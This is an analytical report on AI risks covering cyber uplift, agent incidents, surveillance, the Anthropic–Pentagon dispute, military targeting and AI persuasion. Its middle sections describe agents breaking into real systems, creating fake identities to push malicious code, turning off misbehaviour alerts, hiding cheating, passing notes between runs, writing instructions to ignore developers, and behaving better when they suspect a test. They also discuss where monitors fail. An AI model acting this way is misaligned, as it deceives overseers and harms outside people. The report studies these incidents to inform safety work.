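Missing steps also matter more in biology, where about 95 percent of the Cambridge participants failed to complete the core tasks even with a laboratory provided. Cyberattacks have fewer such steps. Zero Energy ended when the model gained control of a network, but an attacker who wants to kill people or halt an economy must then do lasting damage before defenders restore their systems. Britain's benefits department kept paying pensions while parts of its service were down. AI can still help with much of the attacker's remaining work, because that work also consists largely of operating software.

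For cyberattacks, I think the most important explanation is how recently the abilities appeared, but it can be tested. Attackers have had little time to use the strongest models, and those models come with filters and monitoring. Developers cannot impose either on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders in cyber ability. AISI later measured a narrower gap, though it warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps. A lag of 6 to 10 months from OpenAI's September assessment of Astra would make comparable abilities available to anyone between March and July 2027.

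If attackers with such models still settle for stealing data and demanding ransom, their aims and the remaining difficulties of causing mass harm probably held them back. If hospitals and power companies start to suffer long shutdowns, the calm of 2026 was mostly a matter of timing. Biological attacks are too rare to provide a similar early test. Repeating the Cambridge trial with current models and several times as many participants would provide more evidence in a few months than decades of waiting for an attack.

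## Do misbehaving AI agents make loss of control more likely?

Criminals and spies choose their own targets and use AI to reach them. A loss-of-control scenario does not require anyone to want the harm, but it does require an AI system with a lasting aim that conflicts with what people want. A fault that appears in one task and disappears in the next cannot produce a sustained plan. The system must also be able to hide its aim and have access to something important, such as an AI company's code or a government's networks. Finally, the people who could stop it must miss the signs or act too late.

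Agents can do serious damage without meeting all four conditions. Anthropic's February 2026 threat model also covers models that pursue dangerous goals only in some situations. But people can usually notice an occasional fault, disconnect the system and repair the damage.

Researchers often study misbehaving AI agents in simulations. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. In 2026, agents did comparable things to real organisations.

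### What the agents did

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were trying to get the answers to a benchmark test. The intrusion lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. The agents also communicated secretly and covered up cheating, according to the Breakthrough Journal essay.

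OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic (2026) eventually counted four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup error had connected it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real security company's database. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar events and found none as severe.

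AISI had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

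OpenAI has disclosed other cases. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that Australia's government did not hear about it until September. In October OpenAI said that agents doing two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system that flags misbehaving models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" yet and is checking whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

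| Incident | Apparent aim | Concealment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Answers to a benchmark test | Covered up cheating | Continued for more than four days |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Solving a hacking exercise | Anthropic found none | Anthropic discovered them later in its records |
| AISI's test | Solving a hacking exercise | Fake identities, and edits that made earlier activity look harmless | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour of finding out |
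| OpenAI's internal coding tasks | Unexplained | Turned off alerts about misbehaviour | OpenAI promised more reviews and stricter safety requirements |

In the hacking cases, investigators attributed the agents' behavior to their assigned task and found no goal that lasted beyond it. But the agents gained outside access easily. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have grouped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed test, Anthropic accidentally connected its models to the internet, and AISI deliberately allowed the connection. In all of these cases, Martin said, nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked.

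Nobody outside the companies knows how common such misbehavior is. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most were not public, and none was known to have caused tangible harm. That figure is hard to interpret without the total number of runs. OpenAI published six more cases in September and warned that individual reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

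### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats misalignment risk as a sum of parts. One part is misalignment that someone engineers deliberately. The rest arises by accident in training, and Anthropic divides it by whether the company already has reason to think it exists and by how widely it would appear. Tests should reveal pervasive misalignment because it affects many kinds of task, but they may never create the particular conditions under which context-dependent misalignment appears.

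Anthropic applies its formula to each kind separately, multiplying probability by harm by the share that safeguards miss. An account by thezvi goes through Anthropic's judgements claim by claim.

| Kind of accidental misalignment | Chance and harm | Would safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but its expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
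| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Nearly all the risk can come from a fault that nobody has seen. In an example with invented numbers, if known misalignment certainly exists but would do only 10 units of harm, and safeguards miss a tenth of it, it adds 1 unit to the total expected harm. If severe, pervasive misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing but would do a million units of harm, and safeguards would miss half, it adds 500. The 2026 incidents caused little direct harm, so they affect this total mainly if they change people's estimates of the unseen faults.

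Anthropic rates the engineered part of the risk as low. As thezvi points out, the total would then be at least "low" even if accidental misalignment were negligible, because a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

### Whether a model could hide its misconduct

Anthropic gives low estimates for the unseen faults largely because it has looked for them and found none. Such a search is informative only if a misaligned model would give itself away. If a model has a 5 percent chance of a severe hidden fault, and tests would catch such a fault 95 percent of the time, clean tests lower that chance to about 0.3 percent. If the model could hide the fault well enough that tests would catch it only 20 percent of the time, clean tests lower the chance only to about 4 percent.

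Anthropic's case therefore starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In its tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so, and notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise.

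Anthropic also argues that a model would have to think about or attempt a catastrophic act many times before it succeeded, and that monitors would catch it at least once. If a monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each of 50 independent attempts, it has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one. But a monitor with a blind spot may miss all 50 for the same reason. As an example, thezvi cites Anthropic's search of about 141,000 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Events at OpenAI prompted the search, which found three break-ins that nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

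In September, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught those incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Another type, which looks for sabotage in a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in that case, so a monitor can miss misbehaviour even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

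thezvi disputes the "somewhat likely" in the table too. If severe misalignment were pervasive and still unknown, Anthropic would have missed it in testing, in monitoring and in everyday use, so it would be strange to rely on the same company to contain it. In terms of the formula, the chance that a fault exists undetected and the share of harm that safeguards miss tend to rise together. Estimating them separately makes the product look too small.

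Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less confident after the cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, the immediate cause was AISI's test of Mythos 5, although Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and those tests are much of the reason to think that undetected faults are rare. thezvi would call the risk medium but still thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

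### Honest confusion or convenient reasoning

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. In July it said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September it had withdrawn this explanation, because Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were part of the exercise, despite considerable evidence against this.

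The investigators reached this view by rerunning Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and considers them more severe forms of faults it already knew about.

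In a separate investigation of its own incident, AISI (2026) edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether attacking would be harmful, the model often agreed, and then attacked anyway. It also wrongly described real targets as simulated but never described simulated targets as real, whereas honest confusion should produce some errors of both kinds.

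When Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began it in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). So making models more capable does not inevitably produce this fault, though one developer unknowingly shipped a model with it.

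### Overeager agents or early signs of something worse

Boaz Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, calls the faults of current models "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the literal wording of a task but ignore its intent, or pursue the task so eagerly that it breaks rules any user would want kept. Either way, the failure is related to the task. Barak sees little sign of models that pretend to do one job while pursuing an unrelated goal.

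If Barak is right, developers can use AI to watch AI. A model doing a task and a model checking for cheating have different instructions, and neither has a private goal that would lead them to collude. Either may fail, but adding monitors makes it more likely that cheating is caught, and a monitor can be as capable as the model it watches. More monitors would not help if the models shared a hidden goal.

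The Breakthrough Journal essay takes a similar view of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, which reinforced both the cheating and hiding it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards turned off. The essay compares such tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to find out what breaks. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

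Paul Christiano argues that agents trained for reward may learn to cheat and hide it, which suggests a more worrying reading of the same conduct. On this view, it is only somewhat reassuring that the agents misbehaved to complete their tasks, because an agent could seize resources or disable its overseers for the same reason. dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes a similar division among researchers over whether better containment is enough or developers must change what models pursue.

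An experiment in Anthropic's August report supports part of each reading. Anthropic deliberately turned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 into a model that seeks high scores. The model then cheated more on tasks that involved a score or a grader, including kinds of task it had not been trained on. When told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the evidence or override the check, as Christiano would predict. But on tasks without a score or grader, it still seemed well behaved and showed no sign of becoming more harmful in general.

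OpenAI's September disclosures are harder for either side to explain. Agents on long tasks write summaries of their work so that a fresh copy can continue from them. In 27 summaries, an unreleased model had added instructions unrelated to the task, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI called this extremely rare and saw no obvious gain in reward from it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026). The behavior does not fit Barak's description well because it was unrelated to the task, and it does not fit Christiano's because it brought no obvious reward. It may be a meaningless quirk of training, but nobody has shown that.

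More often, those summaries included an instruction to conceal mistakes or misconduct from the user. OpenAI's monitoring detected this in 2.15 percent of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent of those from GPT-6 Astra, a more capable successor. The eightfold fall is encouraging if the monitoring worked equally well on both models.

The incidents also bear on whether agents would work together against people. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. OpenAI found models in training passing notes between runs that were supposed to be separate. All these agents were trying to solve their own assigned tasks, so Barak could still call the conduct bounded. But their conduct weakens the assumption that copies of a model will act independently, which matters to anyone who uses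 one copy to check another.

Barak warns that even bounded faults could be very harmful once AI systems do high-stakes work, especially if they help build their successors, because each generation might then pass on a slightly larger or smaller fault. A fault that grew by 20 percent each generation would be about six times as large after ten generations, while one that shrank by 20 percent each generation would be about a tenth of its original size. Barak is optimistic that developers can make faults shrink, but says this remains to be seen and that nobody can rule out hidden goals in more capable models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, told Wired the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed.

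The incidents make loss of control seem somewhat more likely than it did a year ago, mostly because agents reached systems that nobody meant them to reach, and several companies took weeks or months to notice. The evidence that any agent had a lasting harmful aim is still very weak. Each discovery also led to tighter controls, which lowers the risk. AISI, for example, is restricting internet access in its hacking exercises and adding monitors that can block an agent as it acts.

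### When a model suspects a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly state in their written reasoning that they may be being tested. AISI considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but listed the models' awareness of being evaluated as a limitation.

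A model that suspects it is being tested can appear safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use. Suppose a model does harm in 3 percent of its test runs. If it suspected a test in 90 percent of the runs and behaved well in all of those, it did harm in 30 percent of the rest, and harm could be ten times as common in real use as in the test. But if it did harm only when it took the setting for a harmless exercise, real use could be safe.

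Nobody can be sure that newer models behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Both newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks its updated training has reduced biased reasoning. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' better behavior.

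The score-seeking version of Opus 4.8 cheated significantly less when Anthropic presented a task as a test for cheating, and it often wrote that it was holding back because that was how to pass the test. The ordinary model's cheating barely changed. The score-seeking model was therefore better than the ordinary one at passing a test for its own fault, which supports thezvi's view that awareness of testing damages the evidence most when a model really is dangerous.

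The alarming evidence is also weaker if the model suspected a test. AISI reports a "mixed picture" of when the agent understood that its actions were real, and a model that attacks when it thinks it is in a hacking exercise may never attack while working for an ordinary customer. The edited transcripts partly resolve this doubt, since Mythos 5 kept attacking when the text described a real victim. But a model could also read that description as part of the exercise.

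Records of ordinary work avoid much of this difficulty, and they matter more for loss of control because agents get lasting access there. Anthropic already uses its strongest models heavily for its own coding, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar conduct outside testing. But the OpenAI agents that turned off their monitoring in October were doing internal coding, so they don't fit the Breakthrough Journal's explanation that every prominent incident came from a test of a model's limits. OpenAI's review of whether its models tend to avoid monitoring could therefore reveal more about the danger than another simulated attack.

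## What AI surveillance already does

Surveillance software usually does what its buyers want, unlike an AI agent that turns off its own monitoring against its developers' wishes. The harm depends on whom a police force, ministry or army decides to watch and what it does with the results. Governments have used such software for years, so the evidence comes mostly from arrests, leaked files and court records, and less from simulations.

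### What AI adds to watching people

AI surveillance tools identify people by their faces, voices or number plates, combine records from separate databases, read messages and posts, and flag people for officers to act on. Police had face recognition, linked databases and risk scores before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Those tools worked best on structured data, such as lists of phone numbers, but most of what people reveal about themselves is in ordinary writing, which a person had to read.

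Language models make it cheap to infer personal information from what people write online. In 2023 Staab, Vero and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models people's Reddit comments and asked them to infer facts such as where each writer lived. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and had it identify people from only their pseudonymous profiles and conversations. It identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in anonymous interviews for Anthropic, with few false matches. The same work would have taken a dedicated investigator hours.

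Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching people across two collections of text. A model picks out details that might identify each writer, a search finds the most likely matches in the other collection, and a model compares the best candidates and rejects false matches. Earlier methods needed structured data, such as the film ratings researchers once used to identify Netflix customers, but this one works on raw text from any platform. They conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects pseudonymous users. However, they could check their results only on people whose identities they already knew, and those people may leave more traces than a careful dissident.

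Because AI agents save labour, they make it worthwhile to identify less prominent people. If an investigator needs four hours for each account, 10,000 accounts take 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. A government relying on investigators would pick a few prominent critics, but with AI agents it could try to identify everyone who posted about a protest. A longer list would also contain more mistakes. If the agents were right nine times in ten, 1,000 of those 10,000 names would be wrong.

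Combining records is also easier now. Amodei (2026) points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, and can do this for very large numbers of people.

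### Police and immigration officers in the United States

American police mostly use face recognition to identify suspects from photographs or video. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after a match. In 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it reviewed, officers had arrested people the software picked out despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Eight is a minimum, since most departments publish little and suspects may never learn that software identified them.

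In these cases, officers treated a lead from the software as proof. A search of a large database will nearly always return somebody who looks like the suspect. If a victim then picks that person out of a line-up, the identification is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software selected the face for its resemblance to the suspect.

Immigration enforcement relies more on combining records. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir, the company behind Maven, a contract worth about $30 million for software called ImmigrationOS. Its purposes include choosing whom to arrest and tracking who has left the country. In June the news site 404 Media reported that ICE officers also had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that could identify a stranger from a photograph of their face. ICE has not published how often the app names the wrong person.

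Some of these agencies want to use language models too. Anthropic's ban on using its models to watch people also affects the FBI, the Secret Service and immigration agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in ČT24's *Firma Anthropic uspěla u soudu ve sporu s Pentagonem*.

### China, and what AI companies can see of it

The best documented case of software marking people for detention predates ChatGPT and comes from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined checkpoint records, phone data and personal files. According to the China Cables, official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious during one week of June 2017. Officials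 sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to detention camps for "education and training" and held another 706 on criminal charges.

The detentions depended mainly on a government willing to lock up two thirds of the people on a list. A better model could have shortened or lengthened the list, depending on what the police asked for.

More recent evidence comes from AI companies' reports on banned accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. Earlier that year, OpenAI had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring posts about protests in Western countries. In both cases ChatGPT helped with paperwork or programming, and OpenAI did not find that it was used to run the surveillance.

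Such reports show that officials have tried to use language models for surveillance. They never include ministries that run open-weight models on their own computers, so they give almost no indication of how often this happens.

### Whether surveillance suppresses dissent

Governments buy cameras where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without cameras would be misleading. If protests are common where cameras are common, the cameras might be useless, or governments might have bought them in response to the protests.

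In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition reduces protest in Chinese cities. They combined nearly three million government purchasing contracts with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest, and found that local governments bought more face recognition after unrest. To measure its effect on later protests, they used the weather, which influences whether people protest and which governments can't control. Weather that favours protest led to less protest in places that had already bought more face recognition than in places that had bought less.

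Suppose, with invented numbers, that good weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in a city with few such cameras, but only from 10 to 11 in a city with many. Something in the second city prevents three protests that would otherwise have happened. The cameras may not be the only cause, because a city that spends heavily on face recognition may also employ more police or censor its local press more strictly. The records of unrest come from news reports, so they omit unreported protests. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of arrest figures. Beraja and colleagues also found that firms with these government contracts went on to develop more commercial software, so buying tools of repression helped the industry that makes them.

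There is some evidence of self-censorship in democracies. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that Wikipedia's articles on terrorism lost readers after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, but those readers apparently stayed away because they thought someone might be watching.

Both studies cover technology that predates today's language models, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for systems that read everyone's messages or identify pseudonymous critics. It is also hard to count people who skip a meeting, lawyers whose clients stop calling, or sources who never contact a journalist. A low number of protests could mean that people are content or that they are afraid.

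### The case for using it

Police forces defend face recognition by citing its results. London's Metropolitan Police, which uses cameras to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist, reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. It scanned more than three million faces, and the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers check each alert before they act, and a person who isn't on the list loses at most a few minutes. However, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black.

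*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) linked police use of face recognition to lower rates of serious violence and homicide across 268 American cities, and found no sign that it widened racial gaps in arrests. Cities that adopt the technology early may differ in other ways, so the link is suggestive but not proof. Still, a few prevented murders would weigh heavily against eight known wrongful arrests, and anyone who wants the technology banned has to account for that possibility.

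National security agencies have a similar argument. Amodei supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and a model that reads intercepted messages in dozens of languages could find a planned attack that human analysts would not have found in time. Agencies rarely publish their successes, so this benefit is as hard to measure as self-censorship among people who fear being watched.

The benefits of AI surveillance depend on limits, such as a short watchlist, an officer who checks matches, and a court that can free people who were wrongly arrested. London's watchlist and Xinjiang's platform both match people against police records, but they differ in who goes on the list and what happens after a match.

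### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government fought publicly over who sets such limits. Both sides submitted their emails to the court, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, both beyond what its commercial rules allowed, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

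In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions and kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

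Both sides seemed to oppose mass surveillance. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Amodei replied that some of it is legal because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with purchased records. If he is right, a contract for all lawful uses would allow some of the surveillance Parnell said the department had no interest in. The published record does not show that the department had used Claude for such surveillance or planned to.

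Defending the department for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor may criticise the government and turn down its business. But if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses, Thayer argues, commanders cannot be sure the system will work. Defenders of the department also argue that voters can remove a president, but not the chief executive of a private company. Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

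Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. The District Court ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in September (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses a "supply chain risk" under the law at issue | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" it |
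| Whether Anthropic's motive matters | Yes, and it acted in good faith | No, only what it does to the product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because of a disagreement over a contract |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

California judge Rita Lin pointed to conduct that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had been ready to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and officials kept negotiating afterwards, with one writing "we are very close here". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing terms it disliked. Seventeen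 former security officials added, in a filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that AI developers would have less reason to set safeguards at all.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

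Neither ruling decides whether agencies may use AI to search purchased records about Americans. Even if Anthropic won completely, its safeguard would be weak. Its limits on military customers exist only in the contract, and it can't enforce them technically or see directly how the department uses Claude. Training may lead the model to refuse some requests, but the ban on mass surveillance depends mainly on the department honoring it.

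### Human control in the Iran war

The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Claude was part of Maven, the targeting software. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

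Maven reduced hours or days of planning to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). One of the first targets hit was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, where missiles killed more than 150 people, around 120 of them children.

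The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. It had its own website, and a wall had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

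Nobody disputes that people kept that outdated record. Former officers told Albergotti that the site was probably on a list that analysts had built up over decades, so the military didn't need AI to find it. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry put more blame on AI. They said some staff at the command in charge relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also cited the rush to prepare an overwhelming first assault and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

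These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have passed on an error that people made, and the officers could have trusted the result more because it came from Maven. Speed makes such errors matter more, even if the software adds none. If one entry in 500 on a target list is out of date and nobody checks, a campaign of 100 strikes would have about an 18 percent chance of hitting at least one wrong site, while a campaign of 13,000 would hit about 26.

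AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, which would probably have shown the new wall. It is unclear whether anyone did. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools that protect civilians and so do not get them. After the strike, Palantir built one such tool, which rechecks the intelligence behind each target.

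A person apparently approved the attack, so it would not have crossed Anthropic's line on autonomous weapons. That limit alone does not ensure that the person has the time or information to refuse. UN-backed investigators concluded in September that US forces had struck the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. They called this reckless and a war crime. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon's own findings, still unpublished on November 26, might show how long anyone spent looking at the target and what Maven displayed when they did.

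## How far AI can manipulate people

AI systems may be able to change people's minds by talking with them, and researchers have tested this on more than 100,000 participants since late 2024. A single conversation often moves an opinion by several points on a 100-point scale, but most of that shift fades within months. These experiments on political opinion are a poor guide to the damage done by fraud and sexual deepfakes, which can cause serious harm without changing anyone's politics.

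### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to think them over. Manipulation deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by stirring up guilt or inventing a deadline. Deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion forcibly takes options away, so its victims may understand exactly what is happening.

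People can use AI to persuade, deceive or coerce others. A political campaign can have a chatbot argue honestly for a tax or lie about an opponent. Fraud depends on deception, but a sexual deepfake (a fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act) can humiliate a schoolgirl even if every classmate knows it is fake. Its maker can also coerce her by threatening to publish it.

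States coerce people too. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help editing reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI saw signs of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

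### What one conversation can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments, which took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers told 19 language models to argue for particular positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

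In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether an AI model could change people's preferences between presidential candidates. More than 2,000 American adults rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then talked with a model that argued for one of the two. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

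Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), and did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The figures for Lin's experiment come from Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

| Experiment | Participants | Typical conversation with AI | Average shift | What remained later |
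|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9 minutes on one political issue | 9.4 points | 36 to 42 percent after a month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than 2,000 in the American experiment | 6 minutes on Trump and Harris | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 in the opinion experiments | 14 minutes on one of ten British policies | About 13 points | About 14 percent after 5 to 10 months |

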